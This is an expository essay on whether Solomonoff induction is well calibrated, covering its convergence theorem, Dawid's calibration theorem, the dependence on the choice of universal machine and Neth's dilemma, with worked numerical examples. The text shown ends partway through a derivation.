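# Is Solomonoff Induction Well Calibrated? What a Universal Predictor Guarantees in Computable and Incomputable Environments

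## The predictor, the environments and the tests of calibration

Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence from the earlier ones. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. The method averages the forecasts of every hypothesis that a computer program can express, giving more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs and adjusting the weights as data arrive. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so the method serves as an ideal against which to compare practical ones. Calibration applies to any probability forecast. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if, in the long run, rain falls on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage.

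In 2013 a newcomer to the forum LessWrong, posting as Jason, asked how well calibrated Solomonoff induction would be if someone could actually calculate it. Would 10% of the hypotheses that it rates 10% likely turn out to be correct? He saw no obvious reason why they should. The method looked to him like a formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, and Occam's razor is only a rule of thumb.

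### Weights and forecasts

The discussion that followed confused prior weights with forecasts. A prior weight is the weight a hypothesis has before any data arrive, and in Solomonoff's scheme each extra bit of program length halves it. A forecast for the next bit of data combines the predictions of all the hypotheses, using weights updated on the data so far.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses. Hypothesis A gives every bit a 0.9 chance of being 1, and hypothesis B gives it a 0.2 chance. A's program is one bit shorter, so A starts with weight 2/3 and B with 1/3. The first forecast is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.2, or about 0.67. Once the bit appears, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that bit, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the bit is 1, A's weight rises to 0.9 and the next forecast is 0.83. If it is 0, A's weight falls to 0.2 and the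 next forecast is 0.34.

Calibration concerns the forecasts, not the prior weights. Forecasts come one per bit without end, so we can collect all those near 0.8 and count how many were followed by a 1. B's starting weight of 1/3 does not correspond to any frequency in this data stream, because B either describes the source of the bits or does not. Jason took the theory to imply that if two possibilities fit the evidence and one is twice as complex as the other, the more complex one should happen a third of the time. Doubling a program from 10 bits to 20 in fact divides its weight by 1,024, but the larger problem is that the theory does not imply any such frequency. Another participant replied that the prior weights need not be exact, because observations can determine the proportions later as long as no possibility starts with far too little weight.

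### Sequences and environments

The data are an endless sequence of bits, which can record, for example, each day's weather as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. An environment is a probability measure μ over such sequences. It is determined by the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x, for every finite string x. The empty string must have probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) must equal μ(x), because a sequence that begins with x must continue with either 0 or 1. The true probability that a 1 comes after x is then μ(x1)/μ(x).

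A fair coin is an environment that gives each string of length t the probability 2^(−t). A fixed sequence such as 010101… is a deterministic environment, which gives that sequence probability 1. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. A coin that lands 1 with probability 0.7 is therefore computable, but a coin is incomputable if no program can generate the digits of its bias.

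A predictor is a rule that turns each finite string into a forecast, the probability that the next bit is 1. Sterkenburg (2026) sets up the problem this way in *Solomonoff Induction* and points out that every environment μ can also serve as a predictor by forecasting μ(x1)/μ(x) after each string x. Hypotheses, environments and predictors are thus largely the same mathematical objects in different roles.

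### Coin flips into a universal machine

Solomonoff's predictor, M, has two standard constructions. One of them starts from a universal monotone Turing machine. This is an idealised computer that can imitate every other computer of its type. It reads its program from a one-way input tape and writes bits on a one-way output tape, where it can never take a bit back. Now put fair coin flips on the input tape instead of a program that somebody wrote. M(x) is the probability that the output starts with x. Since coin flips produce any particular program p of length ℓ(p) with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), this comes to

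M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output starts with x.

A program is minimal if removing its last bit would stop it from producing x. This condition keeps the sum from counting the same program again with useless bits on the end. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe M as the result of feeding random noise into a universal computer. The preference for simplicity needs no separate rule, because a given short program is more likely to occur by chance than a given long one.

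A small example shows how M produces forecasts and why M(x0) and M(x1) can sum to less than M(x). Suppose that only three minimal programs produce x, with lengths of 3, 5 and 5 bits, so that M(x) = 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 6/32. The 3-bit program next prints a 1, one of the 5-bit programs next prints a 0, and the other loops forever without printing again. Then M(x1) = 4/32 and M(x0) = 1/32, which sum to 5/32. The missing 1/32 is the weight of the program that loops forever.

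M is therefore a semimeasure, which satisfies the conditions for a measure with "at most" in place of "equals", so some probability can be lost at each step. In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove a positive lower bound on M's loss at every string, so the loss is never zero. A calibration test needs forecasts for 0 and 1 that add up to one. Solomonoff's normalisation provides them by rescaling the two values at each step while keeping their ratio. In the toy case, the raw values 4/6 and 1/6 become 4/5 and 1/5. Calibration should therefore be tested on this normalised M.

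### The weighted mixture

The other construction adds up hypotheses directly, as in the example with A and B, but over an infinite class. Each member ν of the class gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)), and

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines K(μ), for an environment μ, as the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that computes μ. A self-delimiting program marks its own end, which guarantees that the weights add up to no more than one. K is small for a fair coin, but it is more than three million bits for a coin whose bias has a million patternless decimal digits, since the program must contain those digits. K depends on the choice of universal machine, but switching machines changes it by at most a constant that is the same for all environments.

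The sum runs over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce increasing lower bounds that converge to the right value, though the program need not indicate how close each bound is. The class includes every computable environment. Sterkenburg explains the extension beyond computable measures as a way around a logical obstacle. No program can list exactly the computable measures, and any mixture that covers them all falls outside their class. The wider class contains its own mixture, and a program can list its members by listing all monotone machines.

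M also belongs to this class. A program can run all possible inputs to the universal machine in parallel and add 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total whenever a minimal program p finishes printing x. The total rises toward M(x), but it may stay constant for a billion steps before rising again, because a program that has not yet printed x may still do so.

The two constructions agree because each program for the universal machine consists of a header, which names some machine T, followed by input for T. Random bits therefore first pick a machine, with a probability fixed by the length of its header, and then provide its input. For a given T, the probability that the output starts with x is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and every such semimeasure comes from some monotone machine. For instance, a machine that copies its input to its output yields the fair-coin environment. M is therefore a weighted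 sum over the whole class, in which the weight of each T is the probability of flipping its header. Wood and colleagues also prove the converse, that every such mixture with lower semicomputable weights is the M of some universal machine.

For one particular machine and the weights 2^(−K(ν)), M and ξ agree up to a constant factor, meaning that for every string x, M(x) is at most a fixed multiple of ξ(x) and ξ(x) is at most a fixed multiple of M(x). The factor applies to the probability of a whole string. It does not guarantee that the two predictors give the next bit the same probability, and Sterkenburg warns against reading it that way. Both predictors are dominant, meaning that for any given computable environment, each gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the environment gives it.

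### Why no program computes M

Dominance also implies that no program can compute M. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof. Suppose a program could compute M. Then another program could use it to print a sequence, choosing 0 whenever M's forecast probability for 1 is above one half, and 1 otherwise. M gives each printed bit a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first t bits a probability of at most 2^(−t). But the sequence comes from a program, so it is a deterministic computable environment, and by dominance M must give all its initial strings a probability of at least some fixed w > 0. These bounds contradict each other once 2^(−t) falls below w, which happens at bit 101 if w = 2^(−100).

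The same argument covers normalised M, which is even further from a usable calculation because its forecasts are only limit computable. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value, but the guesses may move up as well as down, and the user can never know that they have settled.

### A reliability table

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, defines calibration by a procedure. Take all the days on which the forecast was close to some value, find the proportion of them on which it rained, and plot this proportion against the forecast. The forecaster is calibrated if, over an infinite run, the plot is the diagonal. In tabular form, with invented figures for a predictor that has made forecasts for 100 bits and used only four values:

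| Forecast for 1 | Bits with this forecast | 1s among them | Frequency of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |

Only the 0.3 row is off, with 12 ones where 9 would have matched. If the true probability was 0.3 on each of those 30 bits, the standard deviation of the count is about 2.5, so a surplus of three is not very surprising. Small counts affect real tables too. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) reproduces one from 1920 in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. In the bin for 40 to 49%, rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts, or 53%, and one fewer rainy day would have lowered the figure to 47%. Theorems about calibration avoid this problem because they concern the limit as the number of bits in a row grows without bound, and they allow any amount of error at the start.

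A calibration score usually summarizes such a table. It is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, with each row weighted by its number of bits. Here the score is 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.003, where zero means perfect calibration.

### Selection rules

A calibration table that pools all the bits can hide large errors on some of them. For example, after seeing r ones among n bits, Laplace's rule forecasts a 1 with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2). On the alternating sequence 101010…, its forecasts approach one half and half of the bits are 1, so the table shows good calibration. But for the bits that come directly after a 1, the forecasts are still near one half even though all of those bits are 0.

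A selection rule makes such checks precise. It picks which forecasts to examine, using only what is known before the bit in question appears, such as the position in the sequence, the earlier bits and the forecast itself. "Every tenth bit", "bits that follow a 1" and "bits with a forecast between 0.25 and 0.35" are all selection rules, and the last one reproduces a row of the ordinary table. The check compares the average forecast for the selected bits with the frequency of 1s among them. Dawid calls a selection admissible when it meets this timing condition, which is needed because a rule with access to the bit itself could choose only the 0s, and no predictor would pass that check.

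### Sharp and smooth tests

A calibration test must also specify how close two forecasts must be to count as the same. A sharp test sorts forecasts into bins with exact boundaries, and the strictest version gives every distinct value its own bin. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, show how much the result can depend on the binning. Suppose a forecaster announced 30.01% on 200 days, 10 of them rainy, and 29.99% on another 100 days, 80 of them rainy. The forecasts look badly calibrated if the two values have separate bins, where the frequencies of rain are 5% and 80%, but well calibrated if they share a bin, where it rained on 90 of 300 days, exactly 30%.

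A smooth test uses weights that change continuously with the forecast. One version, the tent function, checks calibration at c by giving a forecast c′ the weight 1 − |c′ − c|/δ, or zero if c′ is more than δ from c. With δ = 0.05, a forecast of 0.32 has weight 0.6 in the check at 0.30, and forecasts of 29.99% and 30.01% count almost equally in every check. Another version, set out in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022), keeps the bins but lets a forecast belong partly to several of them, in shares that vary continuously. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) states that a forecaster who passes for one suitably chosen continuous binning passes for all continuous binnings, so the infinitely many ways of drawing the bins don't need separate checks.

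The choice of test affects what can be proved. If the weather responds to the forecast, so that it rains exactly when the announced chance is below 50%, any deterministic forecaster has an average gap of at least 50 percentage points when each forecast value has its own bin. Foster and Hart construct deterministic rules that pass the smooth test to within any chosen tolerance, both in this case and for any other weather. Smooth tests also suit normalised M better because its forecasts typically approach a value without ever repeating one. If each forecast has its own bin, the frequency in every bin is then 0 or 1, and the strictest sharp test is meaningless.

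### Calibrated and uninformative

In the 100-bit table above, 37 bits are 1. A predictor that always output 0.37 would have a calibration score of zero, better than the 0.003 of the predictor in the table, but its predictions would not help distinguish the 1s from the 0s. Dawid makes the same point about a weather forecaster who always states the long-term frequency of rain.

This forecaster lacks refinement, the separation of likely cases from unlikely ones. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, measure refinement by the variance of the outcomes within each bin, averaged over the bins, so a lower score is better. In their example, it rains on odd days and stays dry on even days. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, but their refinement scores are 0 and 0.25. A third forecaster, who says 75% on odd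 days and 25% on even days, separates the rainy days from the dry ones perfectly and has a refinement score of 0. But each forecast is off by 25 percentage points, which gives a calibration score of 1/16.

The two scores add up to the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The table above has a refinement score of 0.165 and a Brier score of 0.168, while the constant forecast of 0.37 scores about 0.233 on both. The predictor in the table is slightly miscalibrated but has a clearly lower, and so better, Brier score. A proof that Solomonoff induction is calibrated would therefore not by itself show that its forecasts are accurate. Selection rules narrow the difference between calibration and accuracy, because a check on suitably chosen bits can show that a constant forecast is miscalibrated on them, as it did for Laplace's formula on the alternating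 sequence.

### Three readings of the question

Whether Solomonoff induction is well calibrated depends on what we assume generates the sequence. Suppose first that normalised M generates it, so that each bit is 1 with exactly the probability just forecast. Then the predictor is calibrated with probability one, as measured by its own distribution. By a theorem of Dawid's, the same holds for any forecaster who obeys the laws of probability. One reply to Jason suggested something close to this, that Solomonoff induction could be calibrated across mathematically possible universes, so that a 10% hypothesis is true in 10% of them. Jason objected that the actual collection of universes might contain five billion that start with 1 and only five that start with 0. His objection is fair, because the predictor's own probabilities do not constrain what actually happens. Oakes (1985) made the same point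 by constructing a source of rain whose probability each day is a function of the forecast and always differs from it.

On a more demanding reading, some computable environment μ generates the data, and the predictor does not have access to μ. Forecasts and frequencies also agree in this case, with probability one under μ. The same predictor M achieves this for every computable μ, because its forecasts approach the true probabilities. Another participant in the 2013 thread cited this convergence theorem in reply to Jason, and it is the best answer he received.

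In the strictest sense, a predictor is well calibrated if it is calibrated on every sequence, with no reference to probability. Normalised M is not well calibrated in this sense. It fails only on sequences that no program can print, because a sequence that a program can print is itself a computable environment.

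## Why the forecasts approach the true probabilities in every computable environment

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that M's forecasts approach the true probabilities in every computable environment μ, with probability one under μ. His theorem bounds the total error over the infinite sequence, and the bound depends on μ only through K(μ), the length of the shortest program that computes μ. The proof uses only one property of M, its dominance, and three steps of ordinary probability theory.

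### Dominance

The mixture ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of those terms is 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x). The whole sum is at least as large as that one term:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x) for every string x.

M agrees with ξ up to a constant factor, so M(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x), where c is the same for all strings and all environments. Normalised M also satisfies this inequality. Given the earlier bits, the probabilities M assigns to 0 and 1 sum to at most one, so rescaling them to sum to one never lowers either of them, and therefore never lowers the probability of a whole string. In the rest of the proof, M stands for normalised M.

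### Excess log loss

Log loss is a penalty on each forecast, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. A predictor that gave that bit a probability of 0.8 loses 0.22, and one that gave it 0.1 loses 2.30. Logarithms turn products into sums, so M's total loss on a string x is −ln M(x). A forecaster who knew μ and used its probabilities would lose −ln μ(x). By dominance, the difference satisfies

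ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + C,

where C = −ln c. This holds for every string of every length.

The earlier example with hypotheses A and B illustrates the inequality. Suppose that A, which gives every bit a 0.9 chance of being 1 and starts with a weight of 2/3, is true and that the first three bits are 111. The mixture forecasts 0.667, 0.830 and 0.883, for a total log loss of 0.716, while A's own forecasts have a total log loss of 0.316. The excess is 0.400. A's starting weight limits the excess to ln(3/2), or about 0.405, whatever bits follow.

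On some strings, M's loss may be lower than μ's. The next step therefore averages the excess over all strings of length n, weighting each by its probability under μ. This expected excess is also at most K(μ) ln 2 + C for every n.

### From log loss to squared error

The total excess is a sum with one term per bit. Let p be the true probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits, and let q be M's forecast. The expected excess loss on that bit is then

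d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity, the relative entropy, is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so errors on different bits cannot cancel. The expected relative entropies for all the bits add up to the expected total excess, which dominance already limits.

Pinsker's inequality, d(p, q) ≥ 2(p − q)², means that the squared difference between two probabilities is at most half their relative entropy. For fixed p, the derivative of d(p, q) − 2(p − q)² with respect to q is (q − p)(1/(q(1 − q)) − 4). The second factor is never negative, because q(1 − q) is at most 1/4. The expression therefore falls until q reaches p, where it is zero, and rises afterwards, so it is never negative. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the relative entropy is 0.0204 and the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.02.

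Putting the steps together, the expected sum of (p − q)² over the entire infinite sequence is at most

K(μ) ln 2 / 2, plus a constant.

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states Solomonoff's theorem in this form. A sum of non-negative terms with a finite expected value is itself finite with probability one, and the terms of a finite sum must shrink to zero. So with probability one under μ, the forecasts approach the true probabilities and are therefore calibrated in the long run. Convergence could still fail on some sequences, which together have probability zero.

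One fixed formula can approach the probabilities of a fair coin, of a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.7, and of the digits of π. The same paper explains that this is possible because different environments typically produce different sequences. The data therefore shift the weights toward the environment that generated them.

### An environment of 100 bits

Suppose that K(μ) = 100, and leave out the constant. The expected sum of squared errors is then at most 100 × 0.693 / 2, or about 34.7. A forecast that is wrong by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most about 3,470 in an endless sequence. Other thresholds give other counts:

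| Size of error | Expected number of forecasts with a larger error, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 139 |
| 0.1 | 3,470 |
| 0.01 | 347,000 |

These are averages over possible runs of data, and a single run could be worse. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives a sharper guarantee for single runs. It uses the squared Hellinger distance, (√q − √p)² + (√(1 − q) − √(1 − p))², which is never smaller than (p − q)². The probability that the sum of these distances exceeds K(μ) ln 2 by more than 10 is at most e^(−5), or about 0.7%. For the 100-bit environment, the sum is below 79.3 in more than 99% of runs, weighted by probability, and in those runs at most 7,930 forecasts are off by more than 0.1.

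Hutter also applies the theorem to decisions. Suppose a person who knows μ always guesses the likelier bit and makes 10,000 wrong guesses on average over some stretch of data. In the 100-bit environment, a person who guesses the same way using M would make at most about 12,500. The ratio between the two counts tends to one as the stretch gets longer and the unavoidable errors accumulate.

If μ gives all its probability to a single sequence, the count is even smaller. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the sequence. M then gives every initial segment of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−100), because that program alone contributes this much to the sum that defines M. Each time M gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the segment falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 100 times.

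No predictor could improve on this much for all environments at once. For example, 2^100 sequences consist of a block of 100 bits followed by 0s forever, and each has a program not much longer than 100 bits. If we choose the block by flipping a fair coin, any predictor will guess wrong on 50 of those bits on average. More generally, Hutter cites a counting argument that errors in proportion to K(μ) are unavoidable for most environments.

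Some environments, though, are much easier to forecast than K(μ) suggests. For the coin whose bias has a million patternless digits, the limit on the sum of squared errors is above one million. But M also dominates Laplace's rule, which bases its forecasts on the frequency of 1s so far. If the bias is near 0.7, the expected excess log loss of Laplace's rule over the first million bits is only about 7. By the argument above, M's expected excess over those bits is at most about 7 plus K(Laplace's rule) ln 2, plus a constant. The K term is small because Laplace's rule has a short program, so M can forecast the coin well long before it could have learned a million digits. Hutter proves this comparison for computable mixtures generally.

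### When the errors occur

The theorem limits how many large errors occur, but not when they occur. For example, a short program prints 10^100 ones followed by zeros forever, so the limit on the total error for this sequence is small. But an even shorter program prints ones forever, and after 10^100 ones M gives another 1 a probability close to 100%. The next bit is a 0, so M makes one of the few large errors the theorem allows after a longer run of accurate forecasts than anyone could ever observe.

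Hutter (2003) points out in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* that convergence with probability one does not by itself show how fast the forecasts converge. The bound on the sum gives some information about speed because it restricts the number of large errors. In his later paper, Hutter calls convergence "rapid" in this sense. He distinguishes it from an instantaneous bound, which would guarantee a small error at a given time, such as on the thousandth bit.

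For independent flips of a coin with a computable bias θ, Hutter states such a bound for a predictor that mixes only coins and weights each bias by its simplicity. The expected squared Hellinger distance on the nth bit is at most a constant times K(θ)/n. For M, which covers every computable environment, he found only a much weaker bound. The weaker bound is easiest to understand for the sequence 111…, where each 1 can stand for a day on which the sun rose. After n ones, M's probability for a 0 is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n.

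Laplace believed that the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and his rule put the chance of no sunrise on the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. As n grows, this chance falls smoothly, roughly as 1/n. M's probability for a 0 is mostly at or below 1/n, but it jumps upward when n is a simple number. For example, it is higher on day 2^20, or 1,048,576, than on an ordinary day nearby. A very short program prints 2^20, so "ones until day 2^20, then a zero" is a simple hypothesis, and no earlier observation can rule it out. The jumps cannot be too large or too frequent, because M's probabilities for a 0 add up to a finite total over all n, whereas those of Laplace's rule add up to infinity.

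The jumps also rule out any computable guarantee of speed, even on this simplest of sequences. Suppose a proposed computable bound on M's error at the nth bit shrinks to zero, however slowly. For each k, let n be the first position where the bound drops below 2^(−k). A program can find this n from k, so K(n) is at most K(k) plus a constant, and K(k) grows only a little faster than the logarithm of k. M's error at that n is therefore at least roughly 1/k, apart from slowly growing factors. This is far more than 2^(−k) once k is large, so the error exceeds the proposed bound infinitely often.

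Hutter also bounds the expected future error after a string x of length n has been observed. Up to a constant, the bound is K(μ | x) ln 2 + K(n) ln 2, where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ when given x as an extra input. In his example, each symbol is a whole picture, and the same picture repeats forever. If describing the picture takes a million bits, the original theorem allows errors on the order of a million. After the picture has appeared once, the observed data contain most of the information in K(μ). A program given the picture needs only the instruction to repeat it, so the bound falls to a small constant.

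### Simplicity and dominance

The proof works for any mixture that gives μ a starting weight w greater than zero, not just the weight 2^(−K(μ)). The same steps limit the expected sum of squared errors to −ln(w)/2, so the forecasts converge for every environment in the mixture. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, in their theory of agents that learn about one another. They call the condition a "grain of truth", a term from game theory meaning that the hypotheses include the true one. Convergence requires nothing else of the environment, and its probabilities may keep changing over time.

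A prior could even favour complicated environments. Suppose all the computable environments are listed in a strange order, with the fair coin in the thousandth place, and the prior gives the environment in place i the weight 2^(−i). The limit for the fair coin is then about 347, compared with one or two for a more sensible list, but the forecasts still approach one half.

Sterkenburg concludes that dominance explains why Solomonoff's predictor is reliable, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. He supports this with a theorem about the construction of M. Suppose we replace the fair coin flips on the input tape with draws from another computable source that gives every single infinite sequence probability zero, such as a biased coin. The suitable universal machines then yield exactly the same class of predictors as before. With biased flips, a shorter program is not always more likely,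 so the link between high probability and short programs depends on how we choose to describe the predictor.

This partly answers Jason's worry about Occam's razor. Convergence depends on the true environment having some positive weight, not on simple explanations being true more often than complicated ones.

Simplicity does affect the size of the limit. Hutter shows that, for every environment μ and any other lower semicomputable prior, K(μ) is at most −log₂ of the weight that prior gives μ, plus the complexity of the prior, up to a constant. Switching from the weights 2^(−K(μ)) to another simple prior can therefore lower the limit by no more than a constant, but may raise it by any amount. This is a good reason to use Solomonoff's weights if the aim is to keep the worst case small across all environments. It is not evidence that the actual environment is simple, and someone who happened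 to have a better prior for that environment would make fewer errors.

Sterkenburg also questions the choice of hypothesis class. A mixture over only the computable measures would converge by the same proof and would need no normalisation. With the wider class, a program can approximate M(x) from below, but it cannot approximate the forecasts that way, so he sees little reason to prefer the more complicated definition if we only want convergence.

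### The choice of universal machine

M and K(μ) both depend on the choice of universal machine, but that choice changes only the constants in the theorem. If two people use different machines, their forecasts will still converge to the true probabilities in any computable environment, and therefore to each other. Before then, their forecasts can differ almost without restriction.

It is easy to build a machine that shows this. Start with an ordinary universal machine U and with any computable forecaster ρ that gives each possible bit a probability of at least 1/128. Now define a new machine that first reads 7,010 bits of input. If all of them are 1s, the machine behaves like U from then on. Otherwise it uses the rest of its input to produce random output with the probabilities that ρ assigns. The new machine is universal, since it can run every program for U with a header of 7,010 ones in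 front. With coin flips on its input tape, the probability that its output starts with x is

(1 − 2^(−7010)) ρ(x) + 2^(−7010) M(x).

For any string x of up to 1,000 bits, ρ(x) is at least 2^(−7000) and M(x) is at most 1, so the second term is less than a thousandth of the total. The new machine's first 1,000 forecasts are therefore within 0.001 of ρ's on every sequence.

Let ρ always forecast a 1 with probability 127/128. Someone using the new machine could see 999 zeros in a row and still give a 99% chance that the next bit is a 1. If the zeros continue, the forecasts change soon afterwards, once the evidence against ρ exceeds 7,010 bits. The convergence theorem also holds for this predictor, but the header adds 7,010 bits to the complexity of nearly every environment, which raises the limit on the sum of squared errors by about 2,430.

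Hutter accepts that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary, where "short" means shorter than the program that translates between two machines. One remedy he suggests is to put existing knowledge in front of the data. If y is a long record of scientific observations and x is the new sequence, the predictor should continue yx rather than x alone. This works for a machine chosen before anyone looks at y. The 7,010-bit machine above would lose its bias early in the record. But for any given y, other machines have headers long enough that their bias lasts through the whole record and into the new data.

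Another reply is to use only natural machines, for which the translating programs should be fairly short. Hutter considers 100, and perhaps even 2^30, a reasonable size for such a constant. A header of 2^30 bits in the construction above would control roughly the first 150 million forecasts. Sterkenburg objects that the theory offers no way to tell which machines are natural, because the convergence theorem holds for all universal machines. Someone may have good independent reasons for preferring one machine, but those reasons are an additional assumption about what the data will be like.

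Sterkenburg also notes that as a sequence grows, the probabilities that two fixed machines give it become similar per bit. But any actual user has a finite sequence, and if the machines are chosen after the sequence, the ratio between their probabilities can be any number.

### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff induction often object that the choice of machine is arbitrary, and the standard reply is that its influence disappears in the limit. Another common objection is that nobody can compute M, to which defenders usually reply that computable approximations exist. In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that these replies cannot be used together. As Sterkenburg explains, no computable approximation is guaranteed to converge in every computable environment, so two approximations need not agree even in the limit.

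For any computable predictor p, there is a computable sequence D on which p gives every bit a probability of at most one half. The construction uses the same trick that shows M is incomputable. Let p′ be a mixture with half its weight on p and half on the hypothesis that the sequence is D. Then p′ is also computable. If the data are D, p′ becomes nearly certain of each next bit, while p never gives it more than one half, so the gap between their forecasts then stays near one half or above forever.

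The usual way to approximate M is to choose a universal machine and cut off its computations after some number of steps. Sterkenburg points out that by this standard every computable prediction method is an approximation of M, because someone can design a universal machine that runs only that method within the cut-off. So p and p′ count as approximations of Solomonoff induction even if they seem artificial, and excluding either would again require a reason to prefer some machines.

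Each computable approximation fails on some computable sequence. If we admitted only approximations that are certain to agree with one another in the limit, they would all fail on the same sequences. We would therefore rule out some computable patterns in advance, and lose the attraction of Solomonoff induction, which is that it rules out none.

A defender could also say that the approximation is only a calculating tool. On this view a person's real probabilities are those of M, and the computer approximates them, much as a calculator approximates π. This would avoid the dilemma if a person or machine could have incomputable probabilities, but it is hard to say what would make that true of a physical system whose every forecast comes from a computable process.

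Solomonoff thought that M could serve as a gold standard despite being incomputable. In support of this, a fixed method of approximation does approach M as its computing time grows without bound. Sterkenburg replies that the standard can't be used to tell which approximation is better at any finite stage, and that this is the only guidance a user needs. His reply seems right about practical methods. People who regard every prior as a personal starting point can accept it without much trouble, because they never claimed that the prior was universal.

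The dilemma has less force against Jason's question, because he supposed that someone could calculate M. That person would not need to approximate M, so they could give the reply about the limit without the one about approximation. The choice of machine would still affect forecasts until the data outweighed the header.

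## From accurate forecasts to long-run calibration

The convergence theorem compares M's forecasts with the true probabilities under μ, which nobody can observe, whereas a calibration table compares the forecasts with outcomes. Dawid's 1982 theorem connects the two comparisons by giving a reason why outcomes should match the true probabilities on average.

### Dawid's theorem

The theorem concerns a coherent forecaster, whose forecasts are all conditional probabilities under a single distribution Π over sequences. Each day he states the probability of rain tomorrow, given everything that has happened so far. A selection rule, fixed in advance, picks some of the days. Dawid proves that, with probability one under Π, if the rule picks infinitely many days, the difference between the proportion of rainy days among them and the average forecast for them tends to zero.

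The proof is easiest to follow in terms of bets. Suppose that on each selected day someone buys a ticket at a price equal to the forecast, and the ticket pays 1 if it rains. Under Π the expected profit on every ticket is zero, whatever the earlier weather was, so no way of choosing the days gives an advantage. Probability theorists call such profits martingale differences. Their average over the selected days equals the proportion of rainy days minus the average forecast, so the theorem amounts to a law of large numbers for these bets.

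To prove it, Dawid divides the profit on the jth selected day by j and adds up the results. Profits on different days are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the variance of a single profit is at most 1/4. The variance of the whole sum is therefore at most

(1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41,

however many days the rule selects. (Here π is the number 3.14159….) A martingale with bounded variance settles down to a finite value with probability one. By a standard result called Kronecker's lemma, the plain average of the profits must then tend to zero. The same argument gives a rate: over n selected days, the difference shrinks faster than n^(−α) for every α below 1/2.

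The theorem therefore applies to every row of a calibration table. A rule may also select forecasts close to 0.3, with a tolerance that shrinks toward zero over time. If the rule selects infinitely many forecasts, the frequency of rain on those days converges to exactly 0.3.

### The forecaster's own probabilities

The theorem holds with probability one under Π, the forecaster's own distribution. It therefore shows that he must expect to be calibrated, though he may turn out not to be. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, mentions a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd day and stay dry on every even day. That person is coherent and must be certain of being calibrated, but a few days of ordinary weather would probably prove him wrong.

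Dawid found this consequence troubling. Suppose a coherent forecaster states a median for each day's maximum temperature, a value he believes the actual maximum has a probability of one half of exceeding. Under his own distribution, whether the temperature exceeds the median each day is like the flip of a fair coin. If it does so on 800 of the first 1,000 days, he gave that outcome a probability below 10^(−80). But his probability that tomorrow's temperature will exceed tomorrow's median is still one half.

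If rain has followed only 20% of his 30% forecasts, the forecaster cannot coherently announce 20% whenever he is inclined to say 30%. His 30% already takes the whole record into account, including his past forecasts and their outcomes, so he would be giving two different probabilities to one event on the same information. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own distributions as tentatively as they treat a statistical system for medical diagnosis, and modify or replace them when they clearly conflict with the facts. He accepted that doing so breaks the rules of coherence and that the replacement might perform no better. Kadane was less worried, because a person with a complete distribution must already have decided how to respond to every possible record. He saw no reason for that person to change course when one of those records occurs.

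M is a complete distribution of this kind. It assigns probability one to its own calibration, but that is no better evidence that it is calibrated than the certainty of the person who is sure about odd and even days. A result about actual data requires an assumption about their source. Dawid discusses one such assumption, that the source belongs to a family of distributions whose unknown parameters can be learned from data. If the forecaster's prior gives some weight to every part of the family, then under weak conditions his forecasts approach the true probabilities, and he is calibrated with probability one under the true distribution.

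### Calibration in every computable environment

For M, the family consists of all computable environments. A short derivation from the two published theorems, Dawid's and Solomonoff's, shows that M is calibrated in each of them.

Let a computable environment μ generate the data. For each bit, let y be the bit itself, p its true probability of being 1 given the earlier bits, and q the forecast of normalised M. The gap between outcome and forecast splits into two parts:

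y − q = (y − p) + (p − q).

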